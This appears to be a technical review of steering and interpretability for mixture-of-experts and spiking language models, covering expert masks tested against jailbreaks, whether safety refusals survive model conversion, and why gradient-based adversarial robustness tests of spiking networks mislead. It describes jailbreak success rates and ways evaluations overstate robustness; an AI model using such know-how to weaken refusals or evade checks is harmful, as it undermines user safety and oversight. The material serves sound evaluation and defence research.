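| Linear probe on averaged scores | 84.7% | 48.5% | 80.0% | 22.6% |

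On the political questions, shuffling the tokens lowered the surrogate's accuracy by less than 4 points but lowered its mask's success rate by almost 50 points. A surrogate that predicts behaviour quite well can therefore still be a poor guide to changing it.

The full LSTM did identify experts that matter. When te Lintelo and colleagues moved the defensive mask's values to random experts, the models resisted fewer jailbreaks than with no mask. But the LSTM can mislead the optimisation. Without the penalty on large masks, the political mask for Qwen3-30B-A3B changed 5,083 of 6,144 scores, yet the share of questions on which the model took no position fell from 20.9% to 19.2%. Te Lintelo and colleagues compare this to an adversarial example, in which many small changes fool a classifier.

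A good mask can also fail if it is too strong. Raising the strength of one model's defensive mask to 1.5 cut its success rate to 20.1%, below the 57.7% it achieved without a mask. Te Lintelo and colleagues therefore chose the penalty and strength by testing masks on the real models. Training a surrogate takes about five minutes on one graphics processor, so it is a convenient way to find candidate masks. Developers still have to test each candidate on the real model.

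## Spiking language models

A unit in a spiking neural network normally sends only pulses, called spikes. It adds up its inputs in an internal value, the membrane potential, and stays silent until that value crosses a threshold. A mixture-of-experts model also leaves many units idle, but its active units compute continuous values. Engineers hope to run spiking networks on neuromorphic chips, which could save energy by doing work only when a spike arrives.

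The standard unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, uses this version:

u_t = 0.95 · v_{t−1} + x_t

s_t = 1 if u_t ≥ 1, otherwise 0

v_t = u_t · (1 − s_t)

Here x_t is the input at time step t, u_t is the potential, s_t is the spike and v_t is the potential left for the next step. The neuron leaks 5% of its potential between steps and resets to zero after a spike. Liu also limits u_t to between −3 and 3, which doesn't matter in this example:

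| Step | Input | Potential | Spike | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.23 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 1 | 0 |

Potentials of 1.23 and 1.69 produce the same spike, so the next unit receives the same signal from both. Adding 0.1 to the first input changes none of the spikes, while adding 0.2 moves the first spike from step 3 to step 2. A steering vector added to the inputs could therefore leave the spikes unchanged or change when the neuron fires.

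Developers make spiking language models by converting a trained dense model or by training a spiking model from scratch. Only a converted model can retain alignment training from its dense original.

### Converting Qwen3-4B into SpikingBrain2.0

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a dense transformer already trained to follow instructions, into a spiking model with 5 billion parameters. Most of the conversion was unrelated to spikes. To process long documents more efficiently, they replaced full attention in 35 of the 36 layers. Nine layers now attend only to selected blocks of earlier text, and 26 compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. The spiking version also rounds the weights and activations of the main linear layers to 8 bits and expands the activations into spikes.

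The new attention initially made the model very bad at predicting text, so Pan and colleagues retrained it in stages:

| Stage | Data | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the original model | 3 billion tokens | 400 |
| Long documents | 11 billion tokens | 2,592 |
| General fine-tuning | 500,000 examples | 384 |
| Reasoning fine-tuning | 500,000 examples | 1,280 |

During distillation, the converted model learned to match the original model's attention outputs and next-token predictions. The total of 4,656 GPU hours is about six days on 32 GPUs.

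Pan and colleagues report that the spikes reduced the model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 63.9% to 63.5%, a relative loss of 0.69%. The original Qwen model averaged 65.9%, so the new attention reduced accuracy more than the spikes did. The spike sequences were 64.31% sparse, meaning that a neuron fired in about 36% of its time steps.

Both figures come from multiple-choice tests run before either round of fine-tuning, so the small loss is not evidence of how the finished spiking model answers requests in its own words.

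### From a number to spikes and back

SpikingBrain2.0 turns each 8-bit activation into seven time steps, one for each binary digit of its size. Suppose the rounding step is 0.02 and an activation is 0.743. Dividing 0.743 by 0.02 and rounding gives 37, which is 32 + 4 + 1, so the neuron spikes three times:

| Value of the time step | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
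| Spike | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the values of the three spikes gives 37 again, and multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.74. The loss of 0.003 comes entirely from rounding, because the expansion into spikes is exact. A negative activation produces the same pattern with negative spikes.

The next layer doesn't have to rebuild the integer before using it. With a weight of 0.5, the three spikes contribute 16, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 18.5, the same as 0.5 × 37. For a whole layer with weight matrix W,

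W · Σ_k 2^k s_k = Σ_k 2^k · W s_k

where s_k holds the spikes at the time step worth 2^k. Every spike is −1, 0 or 1, so the right-hand side needs only additions, subtractions and doubling.

A simpler code gives every spike the same value, so that the integer 5 becomes five spikes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, use this code and show that it also gives the same matrix product. Large integers would need too many spikes, so they round activations to 4 bits. When the integers ran from 0 to 15, typical activations fell near the middle of the range, so one set of layers in LLaMA2-7B averaged 7.52 spikes per activation. Centring the range on zero and allowing negative spikes reduced the average to 1.78. The resulting model averaged 66.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for the original.

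### Whether steering vectors and probes survive the expansion

Because the expansion is exact, a steering vector added just before the rounding must have the same effect in the spiking model as in the ordinary 8-bit model. A linear probe must also give the same answer:

w · h = Δ · Σ_k 2^k (w · s_k)

Here h is the rounded activation vector, Δ is the rounding step (assumed to be the same for all of h), and w contains the probe's weights. The probe can read the spikes directly if it gives each of the seven time steps its proper value and adds them up.

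This follows from the arithmetic rather than from an experiment, and it doesn't hold if researchers treat the spikes as ordinary activations. The integer 63 produces six spikes, while 64 produces only one, at a different time step. A small steering vector that moves an activation from 63 to 64 therefore changes all seven time steps, although the integer they encode changes by only 1. A probe that counts spikes or reads just one time step could make this small change look large.

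Researchers also need access to the integers. In the hardware that Pan and colleagues designed, a control module reads the activations and generates the spikes, so a developer could in principle add the vector there. Adding it would be harder on a chip that passed only spikes between its units.

The rounding can still delete a steering vector, as in other models with low-bit activations, especially at the 4 bits that Xu and colleagues use. They also clip activations to save energy by making more of them zero, and this could remove more of a weak vector.

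A vector taken from the original Qwen model may not transfer to SpikingBrain2.0. SpikingBrain2.0 has new attention layers and was trained on a further 14 billion tokens before fine-tuning, so its concepts may lie in different directions. Distillation brought the attention outputs closer to those of the original, which may have limited the change, but Pan and colleagues did not compare directions or try to transfer a vector.

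### Do spikes make a model easier to interpret?

*Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, *National Science Review*, 2025) argues that conversion can also make language models more interpretable. It describes NSLLM, a family of converted models with 169 million to 13 billion parameters. The benchmark scores for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are identical to those in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

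The text of the NSLLM paper also gives the sparse 1.5-billion-parameter model an average score of 70.54%, but the results table lists that score for the 13-billion-parameter model. The smaller model averaged 39.04%, compared with 45.30% for its baseline, RWKV-4, a conventional model of the same size.

To interpret the models, Xu and colleagues treated each layer as a population of neurons and calculated three statistics from neuroscience. Shannon entropy measures how varied the spikes are, and Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures how unpredictable their dynamics are. Mutual information measures how much a layer's spikes reveal about the activity of the model's first layer.

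In most middle layers, mutual information was higher for unambiguous text than for ambiguous text. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model processes unambiguous text more effectively. But the unambiguous text came from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, and the ambiguous text came from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Topic, length or format could have caused the difference.

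They also found that layers with higher Shannon entropy had higher mutual information. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the mutual information between two signals can't exceed the entropy of either one.

The result most relevant to alignment was that mutual information did not distinguish the questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that spikes could help researchers trace information, intervene in decisions and eventually build models that explain themselves, but their main experiments only measured correlations, without removing or changing any neurons.

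The spikes encode the rounded activations exactly, so they can't contain any information that those activations lack. They do let researchers use methods from neuroscience to study the model.

### Storing a value in the time of one spike

Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, trained spiking versions of BERT and GPT-2 from scratch, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each neuron can spike only once for each input, and the time of the spike stores the value:

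x = t_mid − t_spike

Here t_mid is the middle of the neuron's time window. If the window runs from 0 to 10, a spike at time 3 represents the value 2 and a spike at time 6 represents −1.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives these two spikes, with weights of 0.8 and 0.3. From the moment a spike arrives until time 10, it raises the neuron's potential at a rate equal to its weight:

0.8 · (10 − 3) + 0.3 · (10 − 6) = 6.8

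The neuron's own window runs from time 10 to 20. Its potential then rises at a rate of 1 until it reaches the threshold, here 10.5. This takes 3.7 units of time, so the neuron spikes at 13.7. The stored value is the middle of the window minus the spike time, 15 − 13.7 = 1.3. An ordinary linear layer gives the same result, 0.8 · 2 + 0.3 · (−1) = 1.3.

In general, if Δ is half the length of a window, θ is the threshold and the weights are w_j, the neuron computes

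y = Σ_j w_j x_j + b, with b = Δ · Σ_j w_j + Δ − θ

In the example, the threshold of 10.5 makes b zero. The match with a linear layer is exact as long as the spike falls inside its window, which here limits values to between −5 and 5.

Zhao and colleagues also derived exact versions of averaging, subtraction and squaring. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard spread, also requires an inverse square root. They could only approximate that operation, so they trained two small layers to imitate it and then froze them. Attention isn't fully spiking, because the queries and attention scores remain continuous potentials and the softmax acts on those directly.

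The table compares the one-spike models with GPT-2:

| Test | GPT-2, small | One-spike, small | GPT-2, XL | One-spike, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 37.4 | 40.4 | 20.4 | 26.6 |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA | 32.6% | 25.4% | 51.2% | 39.4% |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 40.7% | 42.5% | 51.6% | 49.5% |

In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which often depends on something much earlier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small errors in spike timing build up over a long context, but did not test this. The perplexity gap was larger for the largest model (30%) than for the small one (8%).

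Training data may explain why the small spiking model did better than GPT-2 on average, especially on school science questions. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and do not report retraining GPT-2 on it.

Each neuron spikes at most once, but about 80% of neurons in the smaller BERT model fire on each input, and in most layers every neuron fires exactly once. In those layers, whether a neuron fired carries no information, so a probe would have to use the spike times. Steering would shift spikes earlier or later within the window. In the example, a steering vector could raise the value of 1.3 by at most 3.7.

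Storing values in spike times also helps with training. Raising the first weight from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the neuron spike 0.07 earlier, so the output has a usable slope. The policy gradient in RLHF could use this slope, unless the neuron fails to spike within its window or the hardware rounds spike times to coarse steps. Liu's leaky neurons have no such slope, so training them requires a surrogate gradient.

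### Keeping a continuous stream beside the spikes

Liu's SymbolicLight combines spikes with a continuous residual stream. Binary spikes enter only some of the linear layers, while attention and the final prediction use the continuous values. Researchers could therefore apply ordinary steering vectors and probes to the stream. But the feed-forward layer in each block converts its intermediate values to 0 or 1, so a small steering change may not affect the layer's output.

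Liu trained four models with 194 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. In samples taken during training, about 90% of the spiking input layer's outputs were zero. The average perplexity was 8.90, compared with 8.27 for a GPT-2 model of similar size that Liu trained on the same data. This comparison is fairer than the one for the one-spike models, although Liu could not confirm that the test documents were absent from the training data.

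### Simulated chips and real hardware

The energy savings are a major reason for building spiking models, but the evidence for them varies widely:

| Model | Source of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain2.0 | Simulated circuit | 46.5% less power than an 8-bit circuit at 500 MHz |
| NSLLM, 1.5 billion parameters | Reprogrammable chip (FPGA) | 13.8 watts, compared with 274.9 for RWKV-4 on a graphics processor |
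| One-spike BERT | Count of spikes | 0.80 spikes per neuron, compared with 1.2 for an earlier spiking model |
| SymbolicLight, 194 million parameters | Ordinary graphics processor | About three times the energy per token of GPT-2 |

Pan and colleagues designed a circuit for multiplying matrices and simulated it with real inputs from the network, but did not manufacture a chip. Their figure compares power, not energy per calculation. The circuit processes the seven time steps one after another, so it may take longer than the 8-bit circuit to do the same work, but they don't report the speed of either circuit. They also report that the model produces its first token 10 times sooner than Qwen on an input of 4 million tokens, but that gain comes from the new attention running on ordinary graphics processors without spikes.

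The NSLLM figures cover only dynamic power, the part that depends on activity. Counting total power reduces the advantage over the graphics processor from about 20-fold to 12-fold. The graphics processor was also handling one request at a time, which leaves much of its capacity unused.

Without specialised hardware, SymbolicLight's software still performs the multiplications by zero. The model generated 22.8 tokens per second, compared with 91.5 for GPT-2.

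### Safety training and testing

Pan and colleagues report no safety benchmark for SpikingBrain2.0, although it could have inherited refusals from the original Qwen model. They do not describe Qwen's preference or safety training. Their reasoning fine-tuning data included safety tasks, but they do not describe any training on human preferences.

The closest experiment to RLHF was a short run of on-policy distillation. The converted model wrote its own answers to maths problems and learned to match the probabilities that a stronger Qwen model gave to each token. This raised its score on the AIME 2024 maths contest from 33.3% to 46.7%. The result suggests that the new architecture can learn from its own samples, as RLHF requires, but the training signal was the stronger model's token probabilities instead of a reward.

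The converted model's refusals are worth testing because the conversion may have weakened them. Refusals usually come from post-training, as does instruction-following, which Pan and colleagues found fell substantially during retraining. After general fine-tuning, the converted model scored 68.8% on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 81.0% for the original. Its score on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, fell less, from 72.5% to 69.1%. Pan and colleagues also chose which layers would keep the more precise form of attention by measuring performance on MMLU and long documents, so their choice took no account of safety.

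The models trained from scratch have no inherited refusal behaviour to lose. Zhao and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models to predict web text and tested them on language modelling and common sense. Liu also trained a SymbolicLight model with 0.8 billion parameters and lists its post-training alignment as "None".

Researchers could test the effects of conversion directly by giving the same harmful and harmless requests to the original Qwen model, to SpikingBrain2.0 at full precision and to its 8-bit version. Any difference between Qwen and the full-precision model would come from the new attention and retraining, and any further change in the 8-bit version would come from rounding. The test wouldn't need a neuromorphic chip, because expanding the 8-bit activations into spikes doesn't change the model's answers.

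## Attribution and probing in spiking classifiers

In a converted language model such as SpikingBrain2.0, the spikes encode integers, so researchers can turn them back into ordinary activations. But most research on explaining spiking networks has used small image or sound classifiers that are trained with all-or-nothing spikes from the start. Their spikes don't encode known integers, so attribution methods have to account for the threshold in every neuron, and probes have to read spikes that are spread over time.

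### The surrogate gradient and its width

A spiking neuron's hard threshold has no usable slope, so developers train with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the threshold's slope with a smooth one in the backward pass. The forward pass normally still uses real spikes, so the method resembles the straight-through estimator for rounded weights.

*Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) uses a common choice of slope:

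∂s/∂u ≈ (γ/2) / (1 + (πγ(u − θ)/2)²)

Here s is the spike, u is the neuron's potential, θ is its threshold and γ sets the steepness. The area under this curve is always 1, so a larger γ concentrates the slope in a narrower band around the threshold:

| Distance from threshold | Slope, γ = 2 | Slope, γ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

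Backpropagation multiplies these slopes from layer to layer. In a chain of three neurons, each 0.5 from its threshold and connected by weights of 1, the product is 0.024 with γ = 2 and 0.001 with γ = 8. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most gradients vanish if the surrogate is too sharp, but that a surrogate that is too flat produces gradients that no longer reflect how the output changes.

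The width can even reverse a ranking. Suppose input A reaches one neuron with a weight of 1 and leaves it 0.1 above its threshold. Input B reaches another neuron with a weight of 4 and leaves it 0.5 above. Both inputs equal 1, and each spike adds 1 to the output. Removing either input silences its neuron, so ablation gives them equal credit:

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 | 1 |
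| Gradient times input, γ = 2 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Gradient times input, γ = 8 | 1.55 | 0.40 |

The finished network does not determine which γ is right. A spiking network needs only its structure and trained parameters to run, so someone who downloads one may not know which surrogate its developers used. Knowing the surrogate would not show which γ is right either, because developers choose it to make training work. *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* used a γ of 2 for the audio networks and 8 in another experiment because those values gave the best accuracy in preliminary runs.

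### When the smooth model and the spiking model disagree

Nicholson (2026), in *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, measured how far a smooth model can differ from the spiking model it stands for. Unlike the usual method, this one also used smooth neuron outputs in the forward pass, so the gradient was exact, but only for the smooth model. Nicholson then kept all the weights, replaced the smooth outputs with hard spikes, and tested the network again.

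The tests were N-MNIST, which contains handwritten digits recorded by an event camera, and DVS Gesture, which contains hand gestures recorded the same way.

| Test and training method | Accuracy, smooth model | Accuracy, hard spikes |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, ordinary | 96.1% | 65.7% |
| N-MNIST, sharpness-aware | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| DVS Gesture, ordinary | 75.0% | 31.8% |
| DVS Gesture, sharpness-aware | 76.9% | 63.3% |

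After ordinary training, the smooth model was right and the spiking model wrong on at least 30% of the N-MNIST images. For those images, a saliency map computed from the smooth model would explain a correct answer that the spiking model did not give.

The gap arises when many neurons are close to their thresholds. Suppose 100 neurons are just below threshold and the smooth version of each outputs 0.45. The next layer receives a total of 45 from the smooth neurons and nothing from the spiking ones. These differences build up across layers and time steps.

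Sharpness-aware training moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware training greatly reduced the gap, but the figures above come from the best of seven settings for each test. Each pass through the data also took about twice as long. Nicholson had not yet compared the method with ordinary training given the same amount of computation, or with adjusting the thresholds after training.

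The usual method uses real spikes in the forward pass, so it explains the network's actual output. However, its gradient is generally biased, and Nicholson's mathematical guarantees don't cover it.

### Checking surrogate saliency against every outcome

A direct way to test saliency is to make the changes it ranks as important and observe the effect. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) did this exhaustively for very small changes in timing, using a classifier that recognises 35 spoken commands. The classifier has 3.3 million parameters and was right on 86.1% of the validation recordings.

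The input is a grid of event counts, with 140 sound features and time bins of 5 milliseconds. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen ran the classifier on every version of the input with one count moved to a neighbouring bin. Of the 725,070 moves, 25,820 changed the predicted word. The classifier was right on 84 of the original recordings, and at least one move made it wrong on 13 of those.

Dikmen then ranked the moves by surrogate gradient. If g is the slope of the runner-up word's score minus the winning word's score, moving a count from bin t to bin t + 1 should change that difference by about

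g_{t+1} − g_t

The table shows how many of the 13 vulnerable recordings a researcher would identify by trying only each recording's top-ranked moves, compared with trying random moves.

| Moves tried per recording | Random, expected number found | Surrogate gradient, number found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 11 |

By this measure, the surrogate gradient was hardly better than chance. Computing gradients for all 34 rival words, and allowing for how far behind each one started, raised the middle figure only to 8. Using the same 8,400 trials on the 21 recordings with the narrowest winning margins, without gradients, found 9.4 on average, although Dikmen chose this selection rule after seeing the main results.

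The measure is coarse. In some recordings so many moves cause an error that any method finds one quickly, and in others only one or two do. One recording had a single harmful move among 6,941, and the gradient ranked it 781st, much better than the middle of the list. In two other recordings, the highest-ranked harmful moves came 4,509th and 5,612th. The test also covers only one trained network and one surrogate.

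### Explanations from spikes alone

Researchers can avoid choosing a surrogate by explaining a network from its spikes. An early method of this kind is the Spike Activation Map, which Kim and Panda introduced in 2021. It makes a heatmap from the intervals between a neuron's spikes and needs no gradients. Like a probe, the map can't show whether the activity affected the answer.

Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that researchers have proposed only a handful of attribution methods for spiking networks. They add a method that highlights the parts of an image that don't fit a chosen class, such as an artifact or a missing region. It depends on a training method that makes neurons active on familiar inputs and almost silent on unfamiliar ones, so it is not a general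 tool for networks trained in other ways.

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies groups of neurons instead of single ones. The researchers trained a spiking image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, which reached 72.2% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They recorded roughly 8,000 neurons per layer on 10,000 images, with four time steps per image. For each neuron, they found the neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincided with its own more often than expected by chance, and called these its functional group.

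A neuron typically stayed almost silent until roughly 5% to 16% of its group fired together. Its firing probability then rose steeply, much like a ReLU's output. Events this large were rare, but neurons in the deepest layer reliably indicated the image's class only during these events. Knowing which members of the group had fired added little to knowing how many had.

The main analyses excluded neurons that fitted the ReLU pattern poorly, so the pattern is less general than it sounds. In one check, this exclusion removed 5,946 neurons from a middle layer, well over half of those sampled, but only 11 from the last layer.

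As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. In the early and middle layers, about as many pairs of neurons were correlated as before, but the characteristic response disappeared. Correlations alone are therefore poor evidence of anything the network has learned. The shuffling also silenced most of the neurons, which could have destroyed the response. The researchers did not test whether silencing or stimulating any group of neurons changed the network's answer, and they name such causal tests as the next step. They also describe a detector for deliberately altered images but give no accuracy for it.

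### Replacing activations

Activation patching provides a causal test. For each of the 5,157 moves that turned a right answer into a wrong one, Dikmen ran the altered recording and replaced the activations at one point in the network with those from the original. The network has two blocks, each with an attention part and a "local" part that combines nearby time steps.

| Activations replaced | Errors repaired, all moves | Errors repaired, average per recording |
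|---|---|---|
| Attention, block 1 | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Local part, block 1 | 71.2% | 92.3% |
| Attention, block 2 | 77.6% | 91.3% |
| Local part, block 2 | 41.2% | 78.5% |

The two columns differ because two recordings account for 68% of the harmful moves. Replacing the full output of either block repaired every error, as it must if the procedure works.

Replacing any one of the four parts was usually enough to fix the error, and the differences between attention and local parts were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so these results don't identify any one part as the source. High repair rates may also be easy to achieve, because in a recording where one move in thousands causes an error, almost any other disturbance might restore the right answer. Inserting activations from a different, harmless move would be a useful control.

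Patching was more informative than measuring how much the activations changed. Of the moves that left the predicted word the same, 88% still changed the final block's output. When that output changed, how much it changed had a median correlation of only 0.05 with how much the correct word's lead over its closest rival changed.

Dikmen also found that the classifier's public code mixed different recordings from a batch within the same neuron's sequence of time steps. Reversing the order of recordings within batches changed 531 of 9,981 predictions. An experimenter who patched a whole batch at once could mistake such changes for effects of the patch, so Dikmen ran the recordings one at a time.

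### Translating the network into a non-spiking one

Another approach is to build a differentiable copy of the spiking network and explain the copy's predictions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Auckland University of Technology, Jung (2026) translates a trained spiking network into an ordinary multi-layer network that keeps the learned weights, then applies SHAP to it. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features according to how much each one adds, averaged over many combinations of the others.

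In the first case study, the copy identified malicious network traffic with up to 87% accuracy, and its explanations agreed with those from an ordinary network. In the second, which modelled depression in individual patients, it picked out anxiety and diet as the main factors, in line with earlier benchmarks.

Agreement with other models makes the explanations plausible, but a faithful copy also has to match the spiking network case by case. Two classifiers that are each 87% accurate can disagree on up to 26% of cases if they make their errors on different ones. This needs checking because, in Nicholson's results, changing only the neurons' output function and keeping the weights changed accuracy by 30 percentage points. An ordinary multi-layer network also has no internal timing, so it can't reproduce an effect that depends on when spikes arrive.

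### Probing counts and timing

A simple way to probe a spiking neuron is to count its spikes. Write its activity over five time steps as a string, with 1 for a spike. The trains 10100 and 00101 both contain two spikes, so a probe of the form

p = σ( w · Σ_t s_t + b )

gives the same answer for both, whatever its weight w. Measuring the gap between spikes doesn't help, because the gap is two steps in each train. A probe with a separate weight for each time step can tell them apart:

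p = σ( Σ_t w_t s_t + b )

With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 8 for the first spike train and 4 for the second. Five time steps allow 32 different spike trains but only six different spike counts.

The rest of the network can respond to the difference too. Suppose an output unit adds 1 to its potential for each incoming spike and loses half its potential between steps. After five steps, its potential is 0.3125 for the input 10100 and 1.25 for 00101.

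Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025), in *Beyond Rate Coding*, tested whether networks trained with surrogate gradients use spike timing. In two speech datasets, one of spoken digits (20 classes) and one of spoken commands (35 classes), they deleted spikes until each input neuron fired the same number of times in every recording. A network given only the spike counts could then do no better than chance.

| Accuracy with counts equalised | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
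|---|---|---|
| Counts only (chance) | 5% | 2.8% |
| Spiking network | 23.3% | 14.7% |
| Spiking network with learned delays | 47.9% | 32.6% |

These scores show that spiking networks can learn from timing alone, but not how much timing matters in normal recordings, because deleting spikes also destroys some timing information. Playing normal recordings backwards gives better evidence, since it keeps every spike count the same. Networks trained on the original digits did worse on the reversed recordings than a network that used only counts, so they must have relied on the order of events.

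Timing between neurons seemed to matter most. Yu and colleagues shifted spikes by random amounts with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds. Accuracy stayed more than 10 percentage points above that of the counts-only network when they shifted each spike separately, but fell to the counts-only level when they shifted all of a neuron's spikes by the same amount. The second method preserves the gaps between a neuron's own spikes but disrupts their alignment with other neurons' spikes. A probe that reads one neuron at a time could therefore miss information in the timing between neurons, even if it uses exact spike times.

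But a timing probe can also find information that the network does not use. Dikmen examined two further speech classifiers whose output depends only on spike counts over the whole recording and over each quarter of it. Of about 1.3 million small timing changes per network, 89,176 in one and 72,380 in the other altered the spikes in the final layer but left all those counts the same. These changes could not affect the output, but they might have changed the result of a probe with a weight for every time step. The right probe therefore depends on which features of the spikes the next part of the network uses.

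### Why gradient-based robustness tests can mislead

Robustness tests search for small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer, and many use gradients to choose them. If the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, the search fails even when such changes exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 and showed that it had made defences for ordinary networks seem more robust than they were.

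Spiking networks have this problem by construction. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that vanishing gradients make gradient-based robustness tests of these networks unreliable. Dikmen's data illustrate the possible error. Testing only the 100 top-ranked moves for each recording would have left 77 of the 84 recordings (92%) classed as safe, but only 71 (85%) withstood every move. Average accuracy was even more misleading. It rose from 84.0% to 84.5% under a random move because some moves corrected wrong answers.

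The choice of surrogate is one source of error. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testers commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which can make the test ineffective. It tests with several surrogates and counts the network as failing if a harmful change is found with any of them. It also uses a search that needs no gradients.

Averaging over time is another possible source. *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing tests typically use time-averaged gradients. If an input has a gradient of +0.4 at one time step and −0.4 at the next, the average is zero, even though changing the input at either step alone could affect the output.

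The training method can also hide weaknesses. Some spiking networks learn by local rules, which replace full backpropagation with signals available at each layer, sometimes sent through fixed random matrices. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) warns that gradients computed through those matrices poorly reflect the real network, so standard tests may overestimate its robustness. The same flaw weakens adversarial training, in which a network is trained on the harmful inputs a test finds. If the test finds only weak examples, the network learns to resist only those.

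Networks whose gradients are mostly zero are harder to interpret. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that SEW-ResNet, a type of spiking network, appeared about as robust without any defence as other networks did with specialised defences. It attributes this to sparse gradients, citing a theoretical result that vulnerability to adversarial changes to the input, relative to random ones, grows with the number of nonzero entries in the gradient. Wang et al. (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, use the same idea in a defence that makes gradients sparser and adds noise to the neurons.

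Sparse gradients could mean that the network is stable, or only that a gradient-based test fails to detect its weaknesses. The true gradient of a hard threshold is zero almost everywhere, yet moving one count by 5 milliseconds changed some of the speech classifier's answers. Distinguishing these explanations requires tests that don't depend on gradients.

Trying every change, as Dikmen did, removes the doubt, but only for very small changes. Each recording had about 7,250 possible single moves on average, and allowing two moves at once would raise that to roughly 26 million pairs.

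## Training without gradients by evolution strategies

Surrogate gradients and straight-through estimators let developers use backpropagation on networks with hard thresholds. Evolution strategies (ES), a family of methods from the 1970s, don't use backpropagation. The developer makes many slightly altered copies of the network, runs and scores each one, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. The training signal doesn't have to pass backwards through the network, so thresholds and rounding steps can't block it.

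### How averaging smooths a jump

Let θ be the network's weights and f(θ) its score, which may jump as the weights change. ES maximises the average score of the altered copies instead:

F(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ]

Here ε is a vector of independent random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. This average is an integral of the score over all possible weights, weighted by a bell curve centred on θ. Moving θ moves only the bell curve, which is smooth, so F has a slope even where f jumps. The logarithm trick behind the policy gradient then gives the formula that Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, use for their method:

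∇F(θ) = (1/σ) · E[ f(θ + σε) · ε ]

With N copies, the usual update for language models is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ_i Z_i ε_i

where Z_i is the score of copy i after subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. The learning rate α absorbs the factor 1/σ.

The single threshold unit from the first section shows how noise can produce a nonzero slope. At the input (1, 1) its sum is 3, above the threshold of 2, so it outputs 3. The slope of that output with respect to a bias added to the sum is zero. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the sum, the unit fires 84.1% of the time and its expected output is 2.52. Raising the bias makes firing more likely, and the slope of the expected output is 3 × 0.242 ≈ 0.73, where 0.242 is the height of the bell curve one standard deviation from its centre. Because x₁ is 1, noise on its weight shifts the sum by the same amount,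 so this weight, which a policy gradient could never adjust, also gets a slope of 0.73.

| Size of the noise | Expected output | Slope with respect to the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.52 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 0.53 |

The size of the noise matters in much the same way as the width of a surrogate gradient. With noise of 0.1, almost no copy crosses the threshold, so ES learns as little as backpropagation would. But ES runs every copy with the real threshold, so it never scores a smooth model that behaves differently from the real one.

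The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. Suppose the developer tries noise in pairs, +v and −v, with a standard deviation of 1. In about two-thirds of pairs, the unit fires both times and the estimated slope is zero. The pair ±1.5 gives an estimate of 2.25. Only the average over many pairs approaches 0.73.

### Cheaper noise for large matrices

A full set of random changes to one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 16.8 million numbers, and every copy needs its own. Sarkar and colleagues reduce this cost with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each copy's change from two thin matrices A and B with r columns each:

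E = A Bᵀ / √r

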